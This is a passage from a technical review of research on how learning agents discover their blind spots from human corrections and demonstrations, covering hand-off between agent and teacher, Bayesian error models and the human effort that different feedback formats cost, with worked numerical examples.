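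The best distance for carrying blind-spot labels forward could be longer. Cai and colleagues carry forward the teacher's specific action, such as a turn of the wheel, which may be wrong half a second later. A blind-spot label records only that the agent's own action is unacceptable, which can remain true until the danger has passed. Cai and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation and assumed that the teacher always knows the best correction, so their results don't show what happens when a teacher intervenes needlessly and the agent carries the mistake forward.

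The moments before a correction can also be informative. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm. One model was trained on the assumption that the robot's behaviour got worse at each step before the person stepped in. Its values predicted the time until the correction with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.12 and 1.18 seconds for models that learned only from what happened after the intervention. Comparing neighbouring steps worked better than comparing all pairs of earlier steps, so the timing of a correction seems to be most informative about gradual, local changes.

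A blind-spot method labels the steps leading up to a correction 0. If people tolerate a decline for a while before they react, giving less weight to the last few 0s may be better. Wang's models assume only that the person's correction is better than what the robot was about to do, not that it is the best possible one. Wang tested how well the models inferred the person's goal and predicted corrections, but not whether they made a robot behave better.

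### Adding corrections to demonstrations

Demonstrations also lack labels near dangerous states, and reviewing them had not helped when the teacher was lenient. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried adding a limited period of supervision instead. They fixed the number of demonstration labels at 250 in Catcher and 1,000 in Flappy Bird, then added increasing numbers of corrections. In Catcher, they also carried the correction labels forward.

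In Catcher, combining both kinds of feedback considerably improved F1 on seen observations and the agent's reward compared with demonstrations alone. Reward also rose in Flappy Bird. However, the agent with both kinds of feedback had more labels in total, and in Catcher some of its advantage may come from the carried-forward labels rather than the mixture itself. More demonstrations from the same optimal teacher would probably have helped less, since they would leave the same gap.

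Corrections helped where reviewing didn't because they added new states instead of relabelling old ones. Each correction gives a true label of 1 at the point where the teacher steps in, and carrying it forward extends that label to the fruit itself. The mismatches in the demonstrations also stay unreviewed, so the agent may still ask for help before it gets near the danger.

Mixing corrections and demonstrations creates a problem for Dawid-Skene, because a label of 1 proves that an observation is a blind spot only if it comes from a correction. A single error table for all labels would lose this distinction. The original Dawid-Skene method has a separate table for each labeller, so one solution would be to treat corrections and demonstrations as two labellers and hold the safe row fixed only for corrections.

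A robot experiment suggests that adding corrections can also help outside games. *ValueFormer* (2026) trained a failure detector on manual annotations, with and without labels from 333 occasions when an operator took over. The added labels raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.69 to 0.94. At a threshold where 5% of harmless video frames triggered an alarm, the share of mistakes flagged before the operator reacted rose from 35% to 95%. This threshold doesn't depend on an estimated base rate, so it avoids the error that made the Catcher agent ask too rarely. But the test labels also came from operator takeovers, so the scores measure how well the detector predicts takeovers, which don't always coincide with robot mistakes.

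## Experiments that separate missing features from ordinary mistakes

The simulated teachers in the experiments so far never made mistakes, and even the varied teacher in Catcher chose only acceptable actions. Real teachers drift out of their lane or forget a step, and an agent that treats these slips as evidence of its own blind spots will ask for help in situations it handles well. Two later studies try to determine why an action differed from the expected one, in particular whether someone was missing a feature of the situation or made an ordinary mistake.

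Ramakrishnan's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration*, distinguishes two ways an agent or person can lack a feature: limited perception, where they cannot observe it, and selective attention, where they could observe it but have learned to focus on other things.

### An agent that ignores what it can sense

*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) studied selective attention. In its version of the ambulance example, the car can detect ambulances, but its policy ignores the detector because the simulator had no ambulances. A predictor that uses the detector can flag the ambulance without also flagging ordinary white cars, which was impossible when the agent had no such feature.

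The teacher has blind spots too. In the paper's example, a person knows how to behave around ambulances but is uncomfortable on highways with large trucks, so they demonstrate mainly on roads without them. The agent has practised extensively among simulated trucks and handles them well. At each step, the method gives control to whichever of the two is less likely to make a serious error, instead of having the agent ask a perfect teacher for help.

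The agent has its policy and Q-values, its simulator data, a limited set of demonstrations and a long list of features it can sense. It gets no corrections and no rewards from the real world.

### Finding the ignored features

The agent first learns to imitate the teacher by fitting a logistic regression to the demonstrations. This model predicts an action from a weighted sum of features. The features with non-zero weights are the agent's estimate of what the teacher pays attention to. The model also predicts what the teacher would do in states the demonstrations didn't cover.

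This step should remove distractors, which are features that differ between the simulator and the real world but don't affect the correct action. In the driving experiment, trees were green in the simulator and red in the real world. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag every real-world state because of the trees. But tree colour doesn't help predict when the teacher changes lanes, so the imitation model should not rely on it.

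Some of the remaining features may duplicate information the agent already has. For example, the agent may measure the distance to the car ahead with a proximity sensor, while the imitation model uses a camera-based car detector. Treating the car detector as a missing feature would make the agent treat every car as a possible blind spot. To avoid this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues first measure how well the agent's and teacher's features together predict the demonstrations. They then try removing each feature that only the teacher seems to use, one at a time, and retrain the model each time. They discard the feature whose removal leaves accuracy highest, provided that accuracy is no lower than at the start, and repeat the process until every further removal would lower accuracy.

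Suppose the combined features predict 92% of the teacher's actions. If accuracy stays at 92% without the car detector, the procedure drops it. Removing the ambulance detector lowers accuracy to 85%, so the procedure keeps that detector and counts it as a missing feature. Removing features one at a time can fail when several matter only in combination, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that it kept enough useful features in their experiments.

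### Deciding whose mistake it was

The agent next labels its data for two blind-spot predictors, one for itself and one for the teacher. In the simulator, it assumes that its own policy is optimal, so it uses its Q-values to estimate what the teacher would probably have done. Its Q-values are unreliable in the demonstrations, because the real world contains things it never trained on, so there it uses the missing features. A feature is active when its value is 1. For example, "ambulance directly behind" is active when an ambulance is directly behind the agent.

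| Source of data | Comparison | Agent's label | Teacher's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Teacher's predicted action is much worse | 0 | 1 |
| Simulator | Teacher's predicted action is about as good | 0 | 0 |
| Demonstrations | Actions match | 0 | 0 |
| Demonstrations | Actions differ and a missing feature is active | 1 | 0 |
| Demonstrations | Actions differ and no missing feature is active | 0 | 1 |

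If the teacher moves over for an ambulance and the agent would have stayed in its lane, the agent is labeled 1. If the teacher changes lanes on an empty road for no visible reason, the agent is labeled 0 and the teacher 1. The teacher's label matters because neither driver has a real blind spot on an empty road. If the teacher made mistakes in 20% of ordinary states and the predictors did not account for this, they would rate both drivers as equally safe in those states, and the car would sometimes give control to the worse one.

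The rule can be wrong in both directions. If the teacher makes a careless move while an ambulance happens to be nearby, the rule assigns the 1 to the agent. The error is more serious when the teacher brakes for black ice that none of the car's sensors can detect. No missing feature is active, so the rule counts the agent's action as safe and the teacher's as a mistake. It would treat evidence of a blind spot as a teacher's mistake whenever the agent cannot sense the danger, as in the earlier game experiments.

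As in the original method, some of the available features must therefore correlate with the blind spots, but not necessarily perfectly. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that an agent with a noisy detector that recognises 30% of ambulances could learn to hand over control in those cases.

### Working out how common each kind of blind spot is

Simulator data are easier to collect than demonstrations, so the two kinds of label are very unbalanced. Suppose the agent has 10,000 simulator states, 20% of which are blind spots for the teacher, and 500 demonstration states, 10% of which are blind spots for the agent. The pooled data contain 2,000 blind-spot labels for the teacher and 50 for the agent, so only about 0.5% of the 10,500 states would seem dangerous for the agent.

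To correct this, the method estimates three real-world shares: α_h for states where only the human teacher has a blind spot, α_a for states where only the agent has one, and α_n for states where neither does. It assumes that the simulator contains only the first and last of these groups, and the demonstrations only the last two. This gives three equations:

α_h / (α_h + α_n) = 0.20

α_a / (α_a + α_n) = 0.10

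α_h + α_a + α_n = 1

The first equation gives α_h = 0.25α_n, and the second gives α_a ≈ 0.111α_n. Substituting both into the third gives 1.361α_n ≈ 1, so neither the teacher nor the agent has a blind spot in about 73.5% of real states. The teacher has one in about 18.4%, and the agent has one in about 8.2%. These last two figures are lower than the original 20% and 10% because the real world also contains the situations that each data source left out.

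The result depends on ambulances being about as common, relative to ordinary traffic, in the demonstrations as in the real world. If a helpful teacher sought out ambulances, so that agent blind spots made up 30% of the demonstrations, the same equations would put the agent's real-world share at about 26%. The equations also assume that no state is a blind spot for both the agent and the human.

The agent resamples its labelled data to match these shares, then trains one random forest to predict its own blind spots and another to predict the teacher's. In the real world, the agent acts if its blind-spot probability is no higher than the teacher's, and otherwise hands control to the teacher. The rule only compares the two probabilities, so either the agent or the teacher always has control, even when both probabilities are high.

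### Results in Catcher and on a simulated highway

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in a new version of Catcher and in a simulated three-lane highway. In both, the "human" was a program trained by reinforcement learning on its own limited version of the task.

| | Catcher | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Feature the agent ignored | Size of the fruit | Ambulances |
| Agent's blind spots | Large blue fruit | Ambulances nearby |
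| Teacher's blind spots | Small red fruit | Trucks nearby |
| Distractors | 20 texture features | 20 tree features |

In Catcher, the agent trained on red and blue fruit of a single size, so it learned to ignore size. The teacher had seen large and small fruit, but only blue ones. A large red fruit would have been new to both, and the method doesn't handle that case.

In both tasks, sharing control brought much more reward than letting either side act alone. It came close to the "optimal hand-off" program, which had trained in the real environment and learned from its rewards when to let each side act. This held as Ramakrishnan and colleagues varied the agent's share of the blind spots. On the highway, rewards fell for every method as ambulances became more common, because in dense traffic there was sometimes no safe action.

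Feature selection was essential. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave the predictors every feature, the agent handed over control at every step and earned no more than the teacher alone. All the examples of agent blind spots came from demonstrations, where the trees were red. The simulator examples, where the trees were green, all showed the agent as safe. The predictors therefore learned to treat red trees, which were everywhere in the real world, as a sign of danger. With feature selection and enough demonstrations, the method ignored the trees and matched the optimal hand-off.

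The researchers also made the driving teacher act at random some of the time. Rewards fell as these random actions became more common, but they fell less for the method than for the alternatives because it gave the agent control in ordinary traffic. The method even earned more reward than the "optimal" hand-off policy, which was trained with a teacher that never acted at random.

These results show that the labelling rule can work when its assumptions hold, as they closely did in these tasks. The simulated teacher's choices depended on features that the agent could also sense, its policy was easy to imitate, and its mistakes were random. A person who habitually reacts too late to ambulances would make systematic mistakes exactly where the missing feature is active, and the agent would receive labels of 1 even if its action was better.

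### Asking people which features matter

The imitation step infers what the teacher cares about from how the teacher acts, but people don't always act on everything they care about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee and concentrates so hard on keeping the cup upright that its distance from a laptop varies between demonstrations. In the paper's model, the probability of a demonstration depends on each feature only through the product β_i × θ_i, where θ_i is how much the feature matters to the person and β_i is how consistently the person attended to it. If the product is near zero, one can't tell from the demonstrations which of the two is small. The 2019 method could give such a feature no weight in its imitation model and drop it as if it were irrelevant, like tree colour.

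Their remedy is to look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, name them to the person and ask for new demonstrations. They tested the explanation step with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations raised its reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With no guidance the reward fell by 0.018, and after people watched the robot's own attempt it fell by 0.016. The effect is small but statistically clear. The robot always named the right feature, so the results don't include the harm from naming a wrong one.

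A person can also say directly whether a feature matters. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), the system asks the user whether a visual change that seems to have caused a failure, such as a mug's new texture, is relevant to the task. For the red trees, one such answer could replace the search through demonstrations.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to turn remarks such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" into changes to the robot's list of features. The system can add a missing feature, remove an irrelevant one, or broaden a narrow one, for instance from laptops to all electronics, which the 2019 method cannot do. In a simulated task that required all three changes, the full system scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.69 for a method that could only add features and 0.83 for one that could only remove them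 from a long list. The language model has to infer what the person means, and the paper acknowledges that this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

All three systems use the features to learn what the robot should do. None trains a blind-spot predictor, so they suggest better ways to find missing features but don't show that the predictor would improve.

### The Generative Error Model

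*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a set-up in which an observer tries to find out which features an actor cannot see. The actor, which can be a program or a person, performs a task while the observer records each real state, the actor's action and whether it was an error. The observer knows every feature that matters and the optimal policy.

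Whether errors come from missing features or ordinary mistakes determines what to do about them. Labeling the jars will help a cook who confuses salt with sugar because the jars look identical, but it won't help one who forgets the recipe. That cook would benefit from more practice or a reminder.

The Generative Error Model describes how an actor could produce an action, in four steps:

1. A list b records which features the actor cannot see, with a 1 for each hidden feature and a 0 for each visible one.
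2. The model removes the hidden features from the real state, which leaves the actor's observation o.
3. The actor fills the gaps with assumptions. The result is s, the state that the actor believes to be real.
4. The actor takes the best action for s with probability 1 − η and a random action with probability η. The number η is the execution noise, which the model allows to range from 1% to 40%.

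The observer then works backwards from the recorded data D with Bayes' rule:

P(b, η | D) ∝ P(b) × P(η) × ∏ᵢ Σₛ P(s | oᵢ) × π*(aᵢ | s, η)

P(b) and P(η) are the observer's beliefs before seeing any data. For each record i, the sum runs over every state the actor might have had in mind, and each term is the probability of that state times the probability of the action aᵢ in it. The product combines all the records. The result is high for combinations of hidden features and noise that would often lead to the recorded actions.

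Suppose an actor should approach green objects and avoid red ones, and has no other actions. It meets ten objects of each colour and approaches nine of each. One explanation is that it can't see colour, assumes everything is green and acts at random 10% of the time. Half of its random actions are approaches, so it approaches with probability 0.95, and the probability of the data is 0.95¹⁸ × 0.05² ≈ 0.001. The other explanation is that it sees colour but acts at random 40% of the time, so it is right with probability 0.8. It was right 10 times and wrong 10 times, so the probability of the data is 0.8¹⁰ × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000001. The first explanation fits about 90,000 times better because nine of the ten errors were approaches to red objects.

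In small tasks, the observer can evaluate the formula for every combination of b and η. In larger tasks, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use Gibbs sampling. The algorithm draws a plausible b given the current η, then a plausible η given the new b, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which a combination appears estimates its probability.

### A colour-blind agent

The first test used a ten-by-ten grid with one object, either green or red. A reinforcement-learning agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it couldn't observe colour and treated every object as green. It also took a random action 10% of the time. The observer had to decide which of three features were hidden from the agent: the horizontal distance to the object, the vertical distance or the colour.

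With 100 data points, the model gave a 70% probability to the correct answer, that only the colour was hidden. Three features have eight possible combinations, so an even guess would give each 12.5%.

The model was much worse at estimating the noise. Its most likely value was 40%, the highest it allowed, when the true value was 10%. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that a higher noise level permits more random behaviour, so it can more easily account for the data. But if the model had predicted everything except the truly random actions, 40% would have fitted worse than 10%, so something else was probably adding to the apparent noise. A grid often has several equally short routes to an object, so an agent may have seemed to act at random when it took a different one from the observer's optimal policy.

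When the agent acted at random 30% of the time, a version of the model with noise fixed at 1% inferred blind spots that didn't exist to account for the random actions. The full model's noise estimate was wrong, but it still attributed most of these actions to noise and recovered the correct blind spot.

### Salt and sugar in a kitchen

In the second test, real people studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes, then prepared 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen. They could look at the menu again for one minute after every five dishes. The kitchen held 14 ingredients, and the recipes called for both salt and sugar, but nothing showed which was which. Participants could therefore make two kinds of error, confusing the salt with the sugar or forgetting what went into a dish.

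Ramakrishnan and colleagues collected 2,420 records, each with a state, an action and whether the action was an error. About 24% of the actions were errors. The model had to find the salt and sugar mistakes, which made up 7.23% of all actions (about 175 records). Other mistakes were more than twice as common, at 16.78% (about 406 records).

To keep the problem manageable, they limited the possible hidden features to the identities of the ingredients at the 14 locations and assumed that at most three were hidden. This leaves 470 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 0.2% of the time. When applied to each participant separately, the model identified the salt and sugar locations, and no others, about 30% of the time. With noise fixed at 1%, it did very poorly because it again mistook forgetfulness for blind spots. With noise fixed at 20%, roughly the true level, it did about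 as well as the full model, which had to estimate the noise.

The model could also estimate what participants believed. For the location that held the salt, the most likely belief was that it held sugar.

An accuracy of 30% is far above chance, but chance is easy to beat. The study compared the full model only with versions of it that had fixed noise, so it doesn't show whether the full model does better than simply counting which ingredients people get wrong most often. But the measure is strict, since finding only the salt counts as a complete failure. Some participants may also have been impossible to diagnose. Someone who correctly guessed which jar held the salt, and stuck to that guess, would have made no salt or sugar errors despite being unable to tell the two apart.

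In the kitchen study, real people had the blind spots, and the observer was a program that knew the correct recipes and the contents of every jar. The study therefore doesn't show that people can expose an agent's blind spots. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe it as the reverse of their earlier work, in which an agent learned about its own limitations from an expert. The gridworld test did involve an agent's blind spot, but its observer also knew everything relevant. To use the model on a self-driving car, developers would need a complete list of the features that matter on the road and the right action in every state. They may have both for a test in a detailed simulator, but they would rarely have them for the real world, where the car's unknown blind spots are the concern.

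### When noise and blind spots look the same

The colour example above was easy because the actor met objects of both colours. Suppose instead that it meets only red objects and approaches 20% of them. It may see colour perfectly but have 40% noise, which makes it choose wrongly 20% of the time. Or it may have no noise but be unable to see colour, and assume an object is green 20% of the time. Every possible sequence of actions towards red objects has the same probability under both explanations, so we need green objects to tell them apart. The first actor would approach 80% of the green objects and the second only 20%.

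Even varied data can fail to separate a missing feature from random mistakes. An actor that can't see colour and guesses green or red with equal probability each time approaches half the objects of each colour. So does an actor that sees colour but acts completely at random. Only prior knowledge can help distinguish the two, such as a belief that trained actors rarely behave at random. Ramakrishnan and colleagues recommend strong priors for this reason, and the model's 40% limit on noise is one such prior.

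Consistent mistakes are also a problem for the model, which treats every error not caused by a hidden feature as random. For example, a cook who has memorised the wrong recipe will make the same mistake each time, which looks more like a blind spot than like noise.

Experiments with real demonstrations have found the same ambiguity. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm estimate how well any of its known features could explain what a person did. They call this estimate situational confidence, and a low value suggests that the person cares about something the robot has no feature for. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee. When they steered it away from a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, confidence was high in 10 of the 12 demonstrations.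 When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, confidence was low for every explanation.

From a different starting position, however, some people's paths avoided both their bodies and the laptop, and the robot became confident that they wanted to protect the laptop. A robot can therefore fail to detect a missing feature when a known feature varies with it. Similarly, an imitation model trained on the same path would have kept distance to the laptop as a feature and left out distance to the person's body.

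The opposite error occurred when Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature for this, but its formula favoured lowering the cup immediately, while most people lowered it gradually. Their natural movements therefore looked like noisy attempts at the robot's ideal path, and a single demonstration often left the robot's estimate of what they wanted uncertain. With all 12 demonstrations, it identified the right feature.

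## What feedback costs in simulated budgets and in human effort

The game experiments measured feedback by the number of labels, so a label from a correction counted the same as one from a demonstration, regardless of the effort each took. Researchers disagree about which takes more human effort. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expected demonstrations to take less, because giving corrections requires watching the agent constantly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) call corrective actions less demanding than whole demonstrations, because people who couldn't complete a task can often suggest a better action at a particular moment.

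Jiang and colleagues use "correction" differently from the blind-spot papers. In their method, the agent acts alone and a person later reviews short recorded segments, so the person doesn't have to react in real time. The person can pick one state in a segment and supply a better action, or give no feedback if every action looks good. Jiang and colleagues agree with the blind-spot papers that live intervention takes continuous attention.

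Reviewing recordings takes much less time than supervising live. In the earlier example, where 2% of large white vehicles are ambulances, the agent needed 149 separate encounters for a 95% chance of at least one true label of 1. If a car meets a large white vehicle every four minutes, a live supervisor has to watch for about 10 hours. Ten-second clips of the same encounters take about 25 minutes to review. But about three of the 149 vehicles would be ambulances, and the car would have driven on in front of them before anyone reviewed the clips.

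### Skill and missed errors

*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) argues that good demonstrations are hard to give. To demonstrate a task by guiding a robot arm, a person has to control several joints at once. The paper cites a study of an assembly task in which people's skill at assembling by hand barely correlated with their skill at doing it through the robot. A correction can be as simple as a push in the right direction. The argument is weaker for cars, since most people who can supervise one can also drive it.

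Feedback that takes less skill to give may also be less accurate, and then the agent needs more of it. Schmittle and colleagues describe accuracy with a number α between 0 and 1. If the loss from the agent's action is 10 higher than from the best action, by the teacher's own standard, feedback with α = 0.5 points to an action that removes at least 5 of that difference. They prove that the average excess loss per step, over T steps, is at most proportional to 1/(α√T), so an agent may need four times as many steps for the same guarantee if α is halved. The proof assumes that the agent's policy can fit the feedback almost perfectly, which is impossible when states that look the same to the agent need different actions. The experiments used programs as teachers, so they tested learning from rough feedback but not the effort of giving it.

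Missed errors add to watching time in the same way. If a supervisor overlooks half of the ambulances, the 10 hours become 20. The robot may also affect how often people step in. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) studies how a robot's competence and the readability of its movements influence when people correct it and whether they think it needs correcting.

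### Adaptive feedback selection

Simulations can account for human effort by assigning each feedback format a number for the effort it requires. *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) does this for agents that learn which of their actions cause unwanted damage, such as a broken vase. The agent has a fixed budget and repeatedly chooses which states to ask about and in which format.

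The problem differs from learning blind spots. The agent can observe the vase and the type of floor, but nobody has told it that breaking a vase is bad. Once it learns the penalty, it plans a new route. No two states look the same to the agent, so one reliable answer settles whether an action is acceptable in a given state. The number of answers these agents needed is therefore a poor guide to how many a blind-spot predictor would need.

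The table gives the assumed amount of the budget that each feedback format uses and the assumed probability that the person responds. The last column is the F1 score for predicting severe damage in a task where some damage to vases was unavoidable.

| Format | What the person does | Price | Response probability | F1, severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an action chosen at random | 9 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
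| Annotated approval | Also rates how severe the damage would be | 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Correction | Replaces the agent's action if it is unacceptable | 8 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Annotated correction | Also rates how severe the damage would be | 6 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Demonstration mismatch | Shows a safe action, which the agent compares with its own | 5 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Here, a "demonstration" is a single action in a state the algorithm has picked. It most resembles the earlier control in which the agent compared its action with the teacher's at random states, so it avoids the coverage problem of a whole recorded run.

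The listed costs are hard to interpret as the time or mental effort they are supposed to represent, because a yes-or-no answer has the highest cost and a correction has a lower cost when the person also has to rate the damage. Requests that get no response also use up the budget, so the average cost per answer is the listed cost divided by the response probability, or about 11.4 for corrections, 8.3 for demonstration mismatches and 18 for approvals. A budget of 400 would cover about 35 answered rounds of corrections or 48 of demonstration mismatches.

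It is also puzzling that annotated approval had the same F1 scores as plain approval, since it provides more information. Annotated corrections did better than plain ones, which is easier to explain because without a rating the agent treats every unacceptable action as severe.

### How the agent chooses states and formats

The agent asks more questions about groups of similar states where its predictions differ more from the person's answers. It measures this difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. If three groups have average divergences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the agent can ask about 20 states, it picks 12, 6 and 2 states from them, respectively.

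In the 2026 journal version, Anand and Saisubramanian calculate this divergence from the share of a state's actions in each damage category, which can hide mistakes. Suppose the agent predicts that turning left causes severe damage and its other three actions cause none, while the person says that only turning right does. Both distributions have one severe action out of four, so the divergence is 0 even though the agent is wrong about two actions.

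To choose a format f, the agent calculates a score and picks the format with the highest:

score(f) = ψ(f) / (V_f × C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

Here ψ(f) is the response probability, C(f) is the cost, t is the current round, and n_f is how many times the person has given feedback in format f. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The second term encourages the agent to try formats it has rarely used.

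V_f is the average KL divergence between the person's labels and the agent's predictions after it has learned from them. In their workshop paper, Anand and Saisubramanian define V_f as a divergence and state that a lower value is better, because it means that the agent has learned what the feedback contained. The formula therefore correctly divides by V_f, so that a larger value lowers the score. In a later preprint, they call V_f the "information gain" and write that the agent chooses the format that maximizes it, which is misleading.

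With the values in the table and V_f = 0.2 for both formats, the first term is 0.7 / (0.2 × 8) ≈ 0.44 for corrections and 0.6 / (0.2 × 5) = 0.60 for demonstration mismatches. If V_f for corrections falls to 0.1, their first term doubles to about 0.88, which is higher than the term for mismatches. The agent may still ask for a demonstration if it has received few. In round 10, after five corrections and one demonstration, the second terms are about 0.68 and 1.52, so the totals are about 1.55 for corrections and 2.12 for demonstrations.

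If the person's answers only confirm what the agent already predicted, V_f is close to zero and the format gets a high score despite teaching the agent nothing. This might help explain why the agent in the workshop paper mostly chose approval or annotated approval when all formats had the same price and response probability, even though both were much worse than annotated corrections when used alone. Anand and Saisubramanian give a different reason: approvals can cover any action in a state, while corrections cover only what the agent's current policy would do.

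### What the simulations found

In the preprint, Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated tasks. In three of them, a robot crossed a city with grass and puddles, moved through a room with vases, or pushed a box across hazard zones. A program gave the feedback in these three tasks, and they assumed it was immediate and accurate whenever it was available. The fourth task was the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road with ten cars, and the feedback came from recordings of people's play and eye movements.

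Used alone, corrections prevented side effects with the least feedback. Demonstration mismatches required less human guidance but prevented fewer side effects. When the agent used both, the better order depended on the task. In the box-pushing task, demonstrations followed by corrections gave a lower penalty on a smaller budget. In the vase task, starting with corrections was better. Rankings, in which the person picks the safer of two actions, and approvals needed more feedback but worked considerably better when combined with corrections.

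Part of the advantage of corrections comes from how the algorithm uses them. After a correction, it labels the person's action acceptable and every other action unacceptable in that state, so one correction produces four labels if there are four possible actions. When a demonstration differs from the agent's choice, the algorithm labels only that choice, although the person has given the same information about what to do instead. A blind-spot predictor needs a label only for the agent's own action, so it would gain nothing from the other three. Some of the labels are also wrong wherever more than one action is acceptable.

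Feedback that takes people no extra effort can be almost useless. In Freeway, for example, the agent compared its moves with the direction of a player's gaze. Predictions based on gaze were 98.7% accurate, but their F1 for severe harm was zero, because the data had around 300,000 safe states and only 4,000 dangerous ones.

In the preprint, adaptive selection prevented side effects at least as well as the alternatives, including always choosing the lowest-cost format and always choosing the one most likely to get a response. But the agent did its main task less efficiently. In the vase task, its average cost of reaching the goal was 63.0, compared with 36.0 for an agent that ignored side effects. An agent that knew all the penalties in advance averaged 54.5, so some of the extra cost came from imperfect learning.

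In their 2022 work on side effects, which also found that corrections used labels efficiently, Saisubramanian and colleagues let the user set the slack, which is how much performance on the main task the agent may give up. They restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. Letting the agent make a mistake so that someone can correct it may be reasonable when the result is a dirty rug, but not when an ambulance is involved.

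They also consider using the human effort for "environment shaping" instead, in which a person changes the environment so that the agent's usual behaviour does less damage, for example by covering the rug. This can prevent even side effects that the agent couldn't have avoided, and it doesn't depend on how well the agent learns. But it requires control over the environment, which a car's developers don't have on public roads.

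### Equal numbers of labels are not equal effort

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* used the same number of examples for each type of simulated feedback. The datasets had either 10,000 segments of 50 steps each or 10,000 descriptions of groups of similar states and actions. Descriptions and preferences between pairs of descriptions generally worked best, but demonstrations did best in a task with a simulated swimmer.

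These budgets would require different amounts of time and effort from a human teacher. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, watching 10,000 segments to rate them would take about 14 hours. Comparing 10,000 pairs would take about 28 hours, unless people watched both segments at once. Demonstrating 10,000 segments would take as long as rating them, but the person would have to perform the whole time, and steering a simulated swimmer is probably much harder than watching one. The study ranks formats by what an agent can learn from a fixed number of examples, so its ranking doesn't show which format makes the best use of an hour of someone's time.

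### How much effort people report

In the 2026 version of their work, Anand and Saisubramanian replaced the assumed effort values with ratings from 30 people who taught a real robot arm. The arm had to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box without hitting fragile objects. Each person tried four sample questions in each of four formats, then rated the effort, how likely they would be to respond, and the overall workload. The workload scores came from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, and were converted to a scale from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high).

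Demonstrations had the highest average workload at 2.62, and approvals had the lowest at 2.11. The order was reversed in the 2024 simulations, where an approval used 9 units of the budget and a demonstration used 5. Demonstrations and approvals were the only two formats whose workloads differed by a statistically significant amount, so the ratings don't show whether corrections or demonstrations take less effort.

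The set-up also removed most of what makes live corrections demanding. The person first saw the robot's intended action in a simulation. If they judged it unsafe, the real arm moved to the position in question and they guided it by hand to a safe one. Nobody had to watch continuously or react quickly, and the unsafe action happened only on a screen. Unlike a demonstration, a correction required physical work only when the robot was wrong. People gave their ratings after only a few minutes of practice, so the ratings are weak evidence about fatigue after hours of supervision.

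After the practice, each person trained the robot under four conditions. The average penalty for side effects was 3.83 with adaptive selection, which chooses both states and formats, compared with 10.50 when the robot asked only for demonstrations and 11.55 when it chose the format adaptively but picked states at random. An earlier method that selects formats by how reliably a person can use them scored 5.00, which is close to 3.83 given a standard error of 1.21. Average workload was 2.34 with adaptive selection and 2.56 with demonstrations only, but Anand and Saisubramanian report no significant difference. There is good evidence that adaptive selection led to fewer side effects than demonstrations alone, but only weak evidence that people found it easier.

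In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) found that mental load and ease of use differ significantly between types of feedback. They point out that these factors can affect the quality of the data people provide. A tiring format may therefore require more labels as well as more effort per label.

### When the price of watching changes the answer

In a hypothetical example, one minute of driving takes a person one unit of effort, and one minute of watching takes w units. While the agent drives, it makes an unacceptable choice once every 10 minutes, and taking over takes the person 2 units. Each confirmed error therefore takes 10w + 2 units of effort.

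In demonstrations, the teacher avoids many of the dangerous states, so a real error by the agent shows up only once every 20 minutes. Each real error comes with four harmless mismatches, and reviewing each of the five takes half a unit. If a minute counts as one unit, a confirmed error takes 20 + 2.5 = 22.5 units.

Live corrections also risk an accident if the supervisor reacts too late. If this happens in 1% of dangerous situations and each accident does 1,000 units of damage, it adds an average of 10 units of damage per confirmed error.

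| Price of a minute of watching | Correction, without accidents | Correction, with accidents | Reviewed demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 17 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 22 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 32 | 42 | 22.5 |

Without accidents, corrections take less effort overall than demonstrations until watching is about twice as demanding as driving. With accidents, this changes once watching is slightly more demanding than driving. Watching could well be more demanding if long, uneventful stretches make it hard to stay alert. It could also take less effort per robot if one person can supervise several slow robots at once.

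The effort a demonstration takes can change just as much. If the teacher would have made the trip anyway, recording it takes almost no extra effort, leaving only the 2.5 units of reviewing. Even without accidents, corrections would then take less effort only if a minute of watching took less than a twentieth of the effort of a minute of driving.

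## Corrections on physical robots

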